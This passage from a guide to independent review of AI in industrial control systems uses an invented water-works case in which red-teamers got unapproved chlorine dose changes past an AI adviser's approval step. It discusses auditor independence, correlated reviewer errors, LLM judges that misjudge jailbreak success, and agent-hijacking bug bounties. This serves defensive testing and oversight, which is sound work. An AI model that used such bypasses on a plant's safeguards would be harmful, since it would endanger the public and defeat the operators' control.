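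*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes further safeguards for auditors of leading AI companies. Auditors would have to disclose financial relationships, and standard contract terms would stop companies from seeking out a friendly auditor. People moving between auditing and industry, in either direction, would observe a cooling-off period. An operator can copy the cooling-off rule by asking where each reviewer has worked in the past two years, although the choice of two years is a matter of judgement.

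### AEF-1, a standard for AI evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI, has written a standard called AEF-1 for the conditions under which its members work. SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could help someone misuse biology, helped to develop it and has described how it applies each part:

- **Access.** SecureBio tests a version as close as possible to the one the developer will release, with the same tools and safeguards. It also asks for a version without safety filters, to see what the model could do if someone got past them. If the access was insufficient, the public report states this.
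- **Conflicts of interest.** Some developers cover SecureBio's costs, but no funding depends on the results and no developer controls its work. Its reports disclose who paid, or that nobody did.
- **Control of the analysis.** SecureBio chooses the methods and writes its own conclusions. Developers read the report before publication and can point out confidential business information.
- **Methods and results.** Reports describe which tests SecureBio ran, the settings, the results and how long it had access.
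- **Sensitive information.** SecureBio withholds dangerous details and protected intellectual property, but a developer can't remove a result because it is unfavourable. If SecureBio redacts anything, it indicates whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

An operator can put most of this into a contract with little change. In the contract, "as close as possible to release" would mean the exact version and settings that will run at the plant. The version without filters helps the panel see how much the plant depends on the safeguard. AEF-1's weakness is that evaluators wrote it for themselves. SecureBio's account also describes its own conduct, so an operator should ask to see a past report and the contract behind it before treating AEF-1 membership as evidence.

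### AI Assurance Levels

Even an honest reviewer can't conclude much with little access, so readers of a report need to know how much access the reviewer had. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable AI. At each higher level, the auditor takes less on trust. Brundage's organisation, AVERI, is an institute that promotes such audits.

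| Level | Basis of the audit | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit that leans heavily on information from the company | A particular system has certain properties, provided that the information is right |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | As at AAL-1, plus a broader view of risk across the company |
| AAL-3 | Deeper checks with fewer assumptions; not yet feasible | A fuller judgement on the company's systems, processes and risks, without ruling out serious deception |
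| AAL-4 | Continuing checks designed to withstand deception; not yet feasible | The company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters |

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They recommend it as a starting point for leading AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

The levels grade audits of an AI developer, so a plant has no AAL of its own, but they are still useful for wording a conclusion. A panel at a water works will probably depend on the vendor for the model, its version number and much of its history, which puts the panel's review around AAL-1 at best. The panel can write that the approval step resisted the tests, assuming that the vendor supplied the version it is selling, but it shouldn't write that the step is sound. Stating the assumption lets the accepting authority check it.

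#### A test that neither side can see

Google DeepMind has piloted a technical way for testers to access a model without either side revealing its secrets to the other. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the pilot, which involved AVERI, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and two other organisations. Normally, either the testers have to give the developer their questions or the developer has to give the testers its model. In the pilot, both went into a protected computing environment that hid the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) from the testers and the testers' prompts from Google.

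AVERI ran the first test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the Singapore institute ran the second, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI used unreleased prompts from MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks.

A version of this sealed test could help with bypass findings. It would prevent a vendor from seeing every attack and training its model to block those attacks while leaving similar ones open. SecureBio keeps some of its tasks private for the same reason. But the pilot tested one model and did not audit Google DeepMind. It gave nobody access to training records, staff or safety decisions, all of which Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine. The protected environment was also a Google Cloud product, so the testers relied partly on technology from the company whose model they were testing.

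### What redaction does to a report

A reviewer can have excellent access and still be unable to pass on what it learned, as happened when METR investigated in 2026 how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

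Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and say whether any finding depended heavily on that material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

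Because of the redactions, other people could not weigh all the evidence METR had seen and had to trust its judgement. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second expert with access to it might have read it differently. The redactions did not necessarily make METR's conclusion wrong or less independent.

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also changed the scope of the work midway through, dropping a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion on it. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. This risk is the strongest reason to guarantee access in a contract that the company under review can't cancel at will.

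Redaction can be lighter than this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted text and assessed the redactions against four criteria. A reviewer who sees the removed text can at least judge whether the company had good reason to remove it.

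#### Publication rights at a plant

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their underlying evidence as possible. If they publish only a verdict, Cotra argues, outsiders can't tell a careful investigation from a friendly one, and companies can more easily choose evaluators who will please them. Cotra works at METR but writes in a personal capacity.

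The argument applies to infrastructure, but publishing a working attack on a town's water supply could help an intruder. The reviewer can instead give the evidence to people with a duty to protect it. Brundage and colleagues make a similar split for AI companies, with a summary or redacted version for outsiders and the full report for the board, executives and in some cases regulators. For a bypass finding, the contract should give the reviewer four rights:

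- to send the full report, including raw test records, directly to the accepting authority and the regulator;
- to show it to a second reviewer under the same confidentiality terms;
- to state in any shorter version that someone removed material, and whether the conclusions depend on it;
- to record any test that the vendor or operator stopped or refused, and to treat the question as unanswered.

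The vendor can keep the right to correct factual errors and to mark trade secrets for removal from copies that leave the plant. It should have no right to remove anything from the accepting authority's copy. An accepting authority who signs based on a redacted report is in the same position as METR's readers, but must also take responsibility for the risk.

### Recording the decision and checking it again

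A record of independence can fit on a page or two. It lists the reviewer, the system and version, the worst credible consequence and the grade of independence required. For each of the four ties, it gives the answer and the supporting document, and it describes what the operator did about any tie it allowed. Someone outside the AI project signs and dates the record before the reviewer sees the findings. At the water works, the chair of the audit committee does this. If the accepting authority signed instead, the person who wants the system to run could approve a lenient reviewer.

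A reviewer's ties to a company can change during a review, often because of a job offer. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of METR's team had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down the company's offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. An operator should also ask reviewers to report any job approach when it happens, because someone considering an offer has a strong reason to please the company.

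The operator should repeat the check before the reviewer closes a finding and again before the acceptance decision. It should also do so at once if:

- the vendor or operator offers a reviewer a job or another contract;
- the vendor changes owner, or buys a stake in the laboratory;
- a reviewer helps to design a repair;
- the vendor or operator cuts off access to records or tests;
- the AI gains more control, which may raise the consequence grade. An adviser that starts setting doses without approval needs a new grade even if its software has not changed.

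### Signs that independence has failed

Someone auditing a review afterwards will rarely find an instruction to be lenient. More often they will find traces such as these:

- A severity rating fell between the draft and the final report, and the file contains no new evidence.
- The project manager or vendor saw the ratings before the accepting authority did, and asked for changes other than factual corrections.
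- The final payment falls due when the system starts running.
- The operator replaced a strict reviewer partway through, and the new one closed the findings quickly.
- The report lists a test as passed although the vendor had withdrawn access to it.
- The reviewer's recommended repair appears in the product, and the same reviewer approved it.
- The signature on the independence record is later than the closure of the findings.
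- The reviewer has never rated a finding as serious in years of work for the same client. Good products could explain this, so it is the weakest sign on the list.

None of these proves bias. A rating can fall because a test bench was faulty, and an operator may dismiss a reviewer for poor work. The remedy is to give the raw test records to a second reviewer who has not seen the first ratings. If the two reviewers agree, the original result can stand with a note about what happened; otherwise, the finding stays open.

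### Grading the water works panel

The water company first considers the harm an unapproved dose change could cause. The worst case is probably an underdose, which could expose the whole town to pathogens. Several deaths are credible, because contaminated and poorly chlorinated water killed seven people and made about 2,300 ill in Walkerton, Ontario, in 2000, according to the public inquiry under Dennis O'Connor.

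On the IEC 61508 scale, that calls for at least an independent department, and an independent organisation in harder cases. The company chooses an independent organisation because it has never used a similar system, language models are complex, and both the design and the technology are new to the plant. The audit committee then checks the ties of the three voting members. The details of this example are invented.

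| Tie | AI tester, from the laboratory | Treatment engineer, from another utility | Security specialist, self-employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line management | None | None | None |
| Money | The vendor supplied 3 per cent of the laboratory's income last year, in a fixed fee for testing another product; allowed and recorded | Employer is not negotiating with the vendor; no tie | The water company supplied 45 per cent of last year's income; fails |
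| Authorship | None | None | None |
| Information and publication | The vendor's confidentiality agreement lets it delete any text; fails | Same agreement; fails | Same agreement; fails |

The panel fails at first, although all three members work for outside organisations or for themselves and would have passed a check of their employers alone. The committee replaces the security specialist with one who has not worked for the company or the vendor. It also has the vendor sign a new agreement that gives the operations director and the regulator the full report and lets the vendor mark trade secrets only in other copies. The panel now meets the grade, and the chair signs the record.

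The company's safety manager, who acts as safety assessor, belongs to an independent department at best. Although the possible consequence is the same, this degree of independence is enough for assessing the controller's dose cap, provided that the manager did not design it. The cap contains no AI and works like many others in the industry. If the company adds a minimum-dose limit and the safety manager writes its specification, somebody else will have to assess that limit.

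## Evidence that independence changes what reviewers report

Independent review costs money and delays projects, so an operator may want evidence that an outsider will report faults a friendlier reviewer would leave out. The best experimental evidence comes from pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution in three seasons and sent the results to the state regulator. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. Despite these safeguards, regulators, auditors and plants all considered the results unreliable.

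Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years. They took 473 plants, mostly textile factories, and randomly placed 233 under new rules while the other 240 kept the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the measurements.
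- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with repeat measurements in both groups. The table shows the share of readings for suspended particles, an air pollutant, that fell just below the legal limit (75 to 100 per cent of it).

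| Who took the reading | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Engineering colleges | 19% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the particle limit, while the colleges reported that 59 per cent did. Across all the pollutants, 29 per cent of auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent.

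Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit when the plant was under the new rules, so the improvement can't have come from more honest firms choosing to work under those rules. This may be the most useful result for an operator, because it means a laboratory's good record under one contract doesn't guarantee the same candour under another.

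The plants' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average). Part of this fall came from a few extreme readings, and when the researchers capped them it was between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The pattern of penalties probably explains this. The regulator ordered power cuts or threatened closure in over 70 per cent of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where plants expected someone to act on them.

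In January 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking for its audits, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the research.

### Why the parts cannot be separated

Duflo and colleagues tested the new rules as a package because they had too few plants to test each part separately. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much a flat fee achieves without the other rules.

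They also argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants still choose their auditors, they can shop for a lenient one even when the fee is flat, and surprise checks are weak because a reputation for leniency still brings in work. Random assignment doesn't help if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements, and without checks an auditor could pocket a higher fee without doing the measurements.

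Some separate evidence supports accuracy pay. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling, but when accuracy pay began, it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. However, accuracy pay started for all of these auditors at once, so another change at the turn of the year could have contributed.

A water company that pays its laboratory a fixed fee, but still chooses the laboratory and never has anyone repeat the laboratory's work, has copied one part of the Gujarat package. It may still benefit, but it can't cite the 80 per cent figure as evidence that it will.

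### How far the result carries over to AI reviews

Laboratories that test AI systems face a similar conflict of interest, because they also want their next contract. Brundage and colleagues note that AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use non-public information. They say alternatives to payment by the audited company should be explored urgently.

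The effect is probably a different size for AI testing, though likely in the same direction. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the estimated cost of doing one properly, so some auditors presumably invented readings. A specialist AI laboratory is more likely to stop testing early or soften its wording than to invent results. If a laboratory bids far below the cost of the tests, the operator has reason to ask which ones it will leave out.

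Checking an AI review is harder than checking a pollution audit, because attack results vary by chance. Suppose the true success rate against the approval step at the water works is 2 per cent. Repeating all 200 attempts would usually produce between 1 and 8 successes, even if both teams worked perfectly, so a bonus for reporting the same number of successes as the repeat would mostly reward luck.

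A better check is for a second tester to pick 40 of the 200 attempts at random, without warning, and look in the controller's log for a dose change with no approval. Whether an attempt caused such a change has a definite answer, much like a pollution reading, while a severity rating can only be checked against another person's judgement.

Random assignment also requires several qualified laboratories, and a single utility may struggle to find two. A group of utilities could pay into a shared fund and let their regulator or trade association pick a laboratory at random from those that pass the checks on independence. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the US body that oversees company accountants. A similar organisation could do the repeat checks.

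### Delegated approval of the Boeing 737 MAX

Gujarat's auditors worked for separate firms. Aviation offers a well-documented case in which reviewers worked for the manufacturer itself.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved the aircraft but delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, who represented the FAA while remaining on Boeing's payroll. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw the work of about 1,500 such employees, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities.

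According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's final report on the Boeing 737 MAX (2020), a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS activating when it should not have, and considered the result catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but none told the agency, and the rules didn't require them to. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded perceived possible undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

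The FAA also lost track of the design. Key FAA certification engineers told the US Department of Transportation's inspector general (2020) that they didn't know Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, although the agency's flight-test staff did.

There is still a good case for delegation. A manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best, and a regulator could hardly hire enough people to replace them. Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told a Senate hearing in March 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the FAA is sufficiently involved. It judged that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to independently assess how Boeing proposed to certify it. Congress kept delegation when it changed the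 law in December 2020, but required the FAA to approve individual representatives and prohibited companies from interfering with them.

The House committee also found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own specialists in Boeing's favour on other safety questions, so making every reviewer a government employee would not have fully solved the problem.

This is one case with no comparison group, so nobody knows whether FAA engineers would have caught the fault. But it does show how a review can fail without anyone inventing a result. Alarming information stayed with people who had little reason to pass it on. The vendor of an AI system can also run useful tests, but the operator's contract should require the vendor's testers to send alarming results directly to the independent reviewer. The reviewer should also do its own examination of any function that is new or has become more powerful.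 For example, if the vendor doubled the largest dose change the chlorine adviser could propose, the panel should hear about it before the plant does anything with the new version.

### Why a second reviewer may add little

An operator might hire a second reviewer to catch the first one's mistakes, but this helps less if both tend to make the same ones. Two reviewers with no ties to the vendor can still overlook the same fault because they trained in the same methods, read the same vendor briefing or used the same faulty test bench.

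Suppose each reviewer misses 20 per cent of serious faults. If their errors are statistically independent, so that one missing a fault makes the other no more likely to miss it, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. If their errors are correlated, the share that both miss is:

p² + r·p(1−p)

Here p is each reviewer's miss rate and r is the correlation between their misses, from 0 (no correlation) to 1 (they always miss the same faults). The first term is the overlap expected by chance. The second is the extra overlap due to correlation, which is r times the variance of a single reviewer's misses, p(1−p).

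| Correlation r | Serious faults both miss | Chance that the second reviewer catches a fault the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

If two reviewers each miss 20 per cent of faults and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, 12 per cent of faults escape both. If their errors were independent, only 4 per cent would, so the correlation halves the benefit of the second review. A less skilled reviewer with different blind spots can reduce missed faults further. If the second reviewer misses 40 per cent of faults but the errors are independent, 8 per cent escape both. This is a good reason to put a treatment engineer and an AI tester on the same panel instead of two AI testers.

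The table counts a fault as caught if either reviewer reports it. If the panel acted only when both agreed, and their errors were independent, it would miss 36 per cent of serious faults, compared with 20 per cent for one reviewer working alone. One reviewer's objection should therefore be enough to keep a question open until the panel has answered it.

An operator can estimate r by planting known faults in a practice file. If two reviewers examine 50 planted faults separately and each misses 10, including 6 that both miss, the joint miss rate is 12 per cent and r is 0.5. Fifty faults give only a rough estimate, but that is better than assuming r is zero. The reviewers need to write down their conclusions before they talk to each other, or one may adopt the other's mistake.

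### AI models as reviewers

A review panel of several AI models is less useful than it looks, because the models share errors. Operators will be tempted to use such panels because AI models are cheap and fast enough to read every test record.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to err together, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. The 60 per cent figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not a value of r, but it is strong evidence against setting r at zero. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025)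 found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

Goel and colleagues also found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. A vendor who uses a model to write a repair should therefore not have the same model, or a similar one, judge whether the repair is good enough.

#### Judging what matters

Reviewers also have to decide which problems matter most, and models have done badly on a similar task. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers had preferred. In each of the 92 pairs, a researcher who felt strongly confident had scored one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for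 human experts. Each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance, and almost all the others scored within the range expected from guessing.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents, but both scored near chance on TASTE.

Baig and colleagues identified two causes that would also matter in a safety review. Swapping the order of the proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite guidance against this in their instructions. A model with the same bias might approve a repair because it addresses the wording of a bypass finding, even though the underlying weakness remains.

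The task is hard for people as well. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed 53 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. Overall agreement was no higher after discussion, though it reached 68 per cent among judgements then made with strong confidence. The 77 per cent estimate comes from pairs selected because one researcher had a clear preference. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

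Research proposals also differ from bypass findings. Whether a dose change went through without approval is a matter of fact, while the value of a research idea may stay disputed for years. TASTE is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can check test records. It is better evidence against letting a model rate severity alone, since rating severity takes judgement similar to that needed to assess research ideas.

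### What an AI reviewer can do well

Models do much better when their work is checked against something other than their own judgment. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception, and benchmarks measured whether each method worked. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

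These results suggest giving an AI reviewer jobs whose results a person can check:

- matching every recorded attack to the plant's log and listing any dose change without an approval;
- comparing the version and settings under test with those that will run at the plant;
- finding tests that appear in the plan but not in the results;
- looking for differences between the draft and final reports that no new evidence explains;
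- proposing further tests for the red team to consider.

Someone needs to check AI models, because even the strongest can fall short of skilled staff. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

The operator should first test the model on records with planted faults, including some that people have missed before. It should also repeat a sample of the checks with the records in a different order and the authors' names removed. If the answers change, the model isn't reliable enough for that job.

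At the water works, the laboratory uses a model from a different company than the one behind the chlorine adviser. The model reads the logs of all 200 attempts and flags six. The panel's AI tester confirms that four of these are the known successes and finds that the other two are false alarms caused by a clock error. The tester also reads 30 randomly chosen logs that the model did not flag and finds nothing new. The three human members rate the finding separately before comparing answers.

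## Taking a bypass finding from report to closure

According to the logs at the water works, 4 of the red team's 200 attempts got a dose change past the approval step. Even so, the team may have tested a version that will never run at the plant, the vendor may fix the symptom but not the cause, or a project manager may mark the finding "closed" because the start date is near. None of the standards covered so far lays out a full procedure for AI in OT, so the one below borrows from software security and plant safety.

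| Step | Input | Decision | Output | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze | The red team's report and the test system | Which exact configuration gave the result | Sealed copies of versions, settings and logs | Red team, with the reviewer checking the copies |
| 2. Reproduce | The sealed copies | Whether the result happens again | A second count of attempts and successes | Reviewer, using a tester who did not run the first tests |
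| 3. Classify | The logs and the written statement of what the safeguard should stop | True bypass, test fault or expected behaviour | A classification with reasons | Reviewer |
| 4. Rate | The plant's hazard analysis and evidence about other protections | How much physical harm could follow | Two severity ratings | Reviewer, with advice from the safety assessor |
| 5. Find the cause | The rated finding and the vendor's records | Why the safeguard failed | A written cause with evidence | Vendor investigates; reviewer accepts or rejects the explanation |
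| 6. Choose a fix | The cause and the plant's constraints | Repair the product, add a barrier or give the AI less control | A change request | Vendor for the product, operator for the plant |
| 7. Retest | The changed system | Whether the fix works and has broken anything else | A retest record | Red team tests; reviewer judges |
| 8. Close or pass on | The whole record | Close, keep open or pass on as residual risk | A closure note or a statement of the remaining risk | Reviewer |

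The vendor, the red team, the project manager and the accepting authority are not allowed to close a finding. The accepting authority can allow the system to run while a finding is open, but the register should then still list the finding as open, with a signature beside it.

### Freezing the evidence and repeating the test

Nobody should change the test system until the red team has copied everything that could affect the result. For an AI product, this includes the model's version, its randomness settings, the vendor's built-in instructions, the plant data it was reading and its permissions. If the vendor hosts the model, an update can make the result impossible to repeat, so the contract should require the vendor to keep the tested version available until closure. The team should also record each file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.

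Forms for reporting AI flaws often don't ask specifically for the details developers need. For *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. Developers told them that to fix a flaw, they need to know the model, its version, and how and where the person used it. Most of the forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box.

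Repeating the test can expose faults in the original one. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, says replication tends to reveal mistakes in the first team's test setup, biased scoring, and results that depend on small changes in wording or settings. It also warns that replication may need a nearly identical model and full documentation, which are often hard to get.

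Failing to reproduce a bypass that rarely works doesn't refute the finding. If each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success, 50 new attempts will all fail about 36 per cent of the time, and a vendor could then truthfully write "could not reproduce". The reviewer should check the original log. If it shows that the controller carried out an unapproved dose change, that one event is enough to keep the finding open.

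### Bypass, test fault or expected behaviour

If the test bench marked every dose change as approved by default, the red team's successes would come from a test fault, and the team would have to repeat the work. If the company's rules let the adviser make tiny corrections without approval, a change within that limit would be expected behaviour.

The reviewer classifies each result using the statement of what the safeguard should stop, which must have been written before the test. A vendor may argue afterwards that the approval step was never meant to cover a particular kind of change. That may be a good reason to rewrite the statement for the next version, but the finding remains valid under the old one. If there isn't enough evidence to classify a result, the result stays open as a possible bypass.

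At the water works, a bypass succeeds if the controller carries out a dose change with no matching approval, which the reviewer can check in a log. Other safeguards have no such log. If a safeguard is supposed to stop the adviser from recommending a dangerous procedure to staff, somebody has to read the answer and decide whether it was dangerous. Red teams often give this job to another language model, known as a judge.

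### How often judges get it wrong

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides the most worrying evidence on judges. The researchers attacked four openly available models and collected 6,642 responses that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. Human labellers considered only 1,437 of them harmful, or 22 per cent. (The paper prints that percentage beside the wrong group.) On a selection balanced between harmful and harmless responses, four other judges did little better than chance. For some kinds of request, they agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong, so a vote among them would not have solved the problem.

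These were hard cases because the researchers left out responses that the first judge considered safe, which would have included many obvious refusals that any judge gets right. But a reported success rate counts only flagged responses, so errors among them matter most.

Some judges do much better. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), a judge agreed with human raters on 94.8 per cent of 97 responses. In all five of its errors, it counted a safe response as a successful attack. A judge's quality evidently depends on the model and the attack, so a good score in one test doesn't show that the judge will be reliable in another.

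Judges also disagree with each other:

- *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that two newer judges gave success rates about 30 per cent apart for the same two models.
- In *ShallowDefend* (2026), every pair of judges agreed more than chance would predict, but only moderately.
- *PandaGuard* (2025) found that a simple judge, which mainly looks for phrases of refusal, reported much higher success rates than language-model judges reading the same outputs.

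Even a fairly accurate judge can badly distort the rate of a rare event. The rate a red team should expect to measure is:

measured rate = (true rate × share of real successes the judge catches) + ((1 − true rate) × share of failures it wrongly flags)

Suppose a safeguard fails in 2 per cent of attempts, and the judge catches every failure but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the attempts the safeguard stopped. The measured failure rate is then 0.02 + (0.98 × 0.05), or 6.9 per cent, and about 70 per cent of the reported bypasses are false.

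The remedy takes little time when successes are rare. In 200 attempts, this judge would flag about 14, and a person can read 14 responses in an afternoon. Someone should also read a random sample of the unflagged responses, because a judge can miss real successes. For larger tests, *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends multiplying the success rate by the judge's precision (the share of flagged successes that are real) and collecting several flagged responses for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

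Government AI institutes give similar advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It advises evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgement on a representative sample, and to document what they changed in a test, why, and how it affected the results. The guide excludes red teaming, but both practices suit that work well.

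### Comparing rates from different red teams

Success rates of 2 per cent and 64 per cent could describe the same safeguard if one report counts individual attempts and the other counts goals reached within 50 attempts. If each attempt independently has a 2 per cent chance of success, an attacker who may try 50 times has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. An operator who receives two such reports on different products may wrongly conclude that the one with the higher figure is far weaker.

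Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this mistake in published research. One study had reported a success rate of 89 per cent for its own attack and 31 per cent for a rival. It had allowed its own attack 392 tries at each goal and counted the best response, but had allowed the rival only one try. An attack that works 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

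Chouldechova and colleagues then sent one model a set of harmful requests 50 times each, with no special attack. At least one attempt succeeded for 83 per cent of the requests. The best sophisticated attack in an earlier study of that model scored 88 per cent, but that study used a different judge, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

They say a comparison is fair only if the rates estimate the same thing and the measurements are valid. Measurements can be invalid even when both teams use the same judge. In their worked example, the judge is 80 per cent accurate on each of two systems, and both systems have a true rate of 50 per cent. The judge's errors are mostly false alarms on one system and mostly missed successes on the other, so the measured rates are 60 and 46 per cent. The test items can also be at fault. In one published set of ten requests meant to break a company's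 policy on political activities, they considered only one a clear violation.

A plant operator can compare two bypass success rates only if the teams used the same definition of success, number of tries per goal, system configuration, level of access and method of judging. Two vendors' reports will rarely meet these conditions. They are easier to meet when comparing results from before and after a repair, because the same team can repeat its tests under the same rules. If the conditions differ, the operator should keep both reports but not rank the products by their rates. A single confirmed success still proves that the bypass is possible.

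### Why the success rate is not the severity

The success rate is how often an attack works, and severity is how much harm it does when it works. Suppose the red team found a second weakness at the water works, which changed the wording of the adviser's shift summary in 120 of 200 attempts. That is 30 times the rate of the dose changes. The dose changes are still more severe if the summary is only for the files, because a false sentence in it harms nobody, whereas an unapproved dose goes straight to a pump.

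The reviewer has to check where the text goes before dismissing it. If the next shift sets the dose by hand from that summary, the false sentence can also affect the pump's dose, though more slowly and through a person who might notice the error.

A low success rate is also poor protection against someone who can keep trying. It helps mainly if the plant limits or detects repeated attempts, and the reviewer should ask for evidence of either.

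Vendors sometimes use the rate to decide which reports to consider. OpenAI (2026) launched a public programme that pays for reports of safety problems, including attacks in which hostile text takes control of a user's AI agent. OpenAI accepts a report of such an attack only if the behaviour is reproducible at least 50 per cent of the time. That threshold is understandable for a company that has to sort reports from the public, but the water works finding would fall far below it. For other harmful actions by its agents, OpenAI instead asks for "plausible and material harm", which is closer to what an operator needs. An operator should not use a vendor's threshold for accepting reports to judge severity.

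#### A scale in plant terms

*Safety Impact* is a ready-made scale based on the consequence categories in IEC 61508. It comes from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software vulnerabilities. The table gives a shortened version of the scale.

| Grade | Physical harm | Effect on protection | What staff must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at worst | Small loss of safety margin | Act well within their abilities |
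| Marginal | Major injuries | A function that supports safety fails, or the margin is gone, without actual harm | Give it their full attention and effort |
| Critical | Loss of life | Parts of the system break but can recover | More than they are capable of |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths | Total loss of the system | Nothing, because they are incapacitated |

A finding gets the highest grade it reaches in any column. The full scale also covers environmental, financial and psychological harm, and its top grade includes an immediate threat to public health. Several deaths are "catastrophic" on this scale but get the second-highest of four grades on the IEC 61508 scale, which determines how independent the reviewer must be. The record should therefore state which scale each grade comes from.

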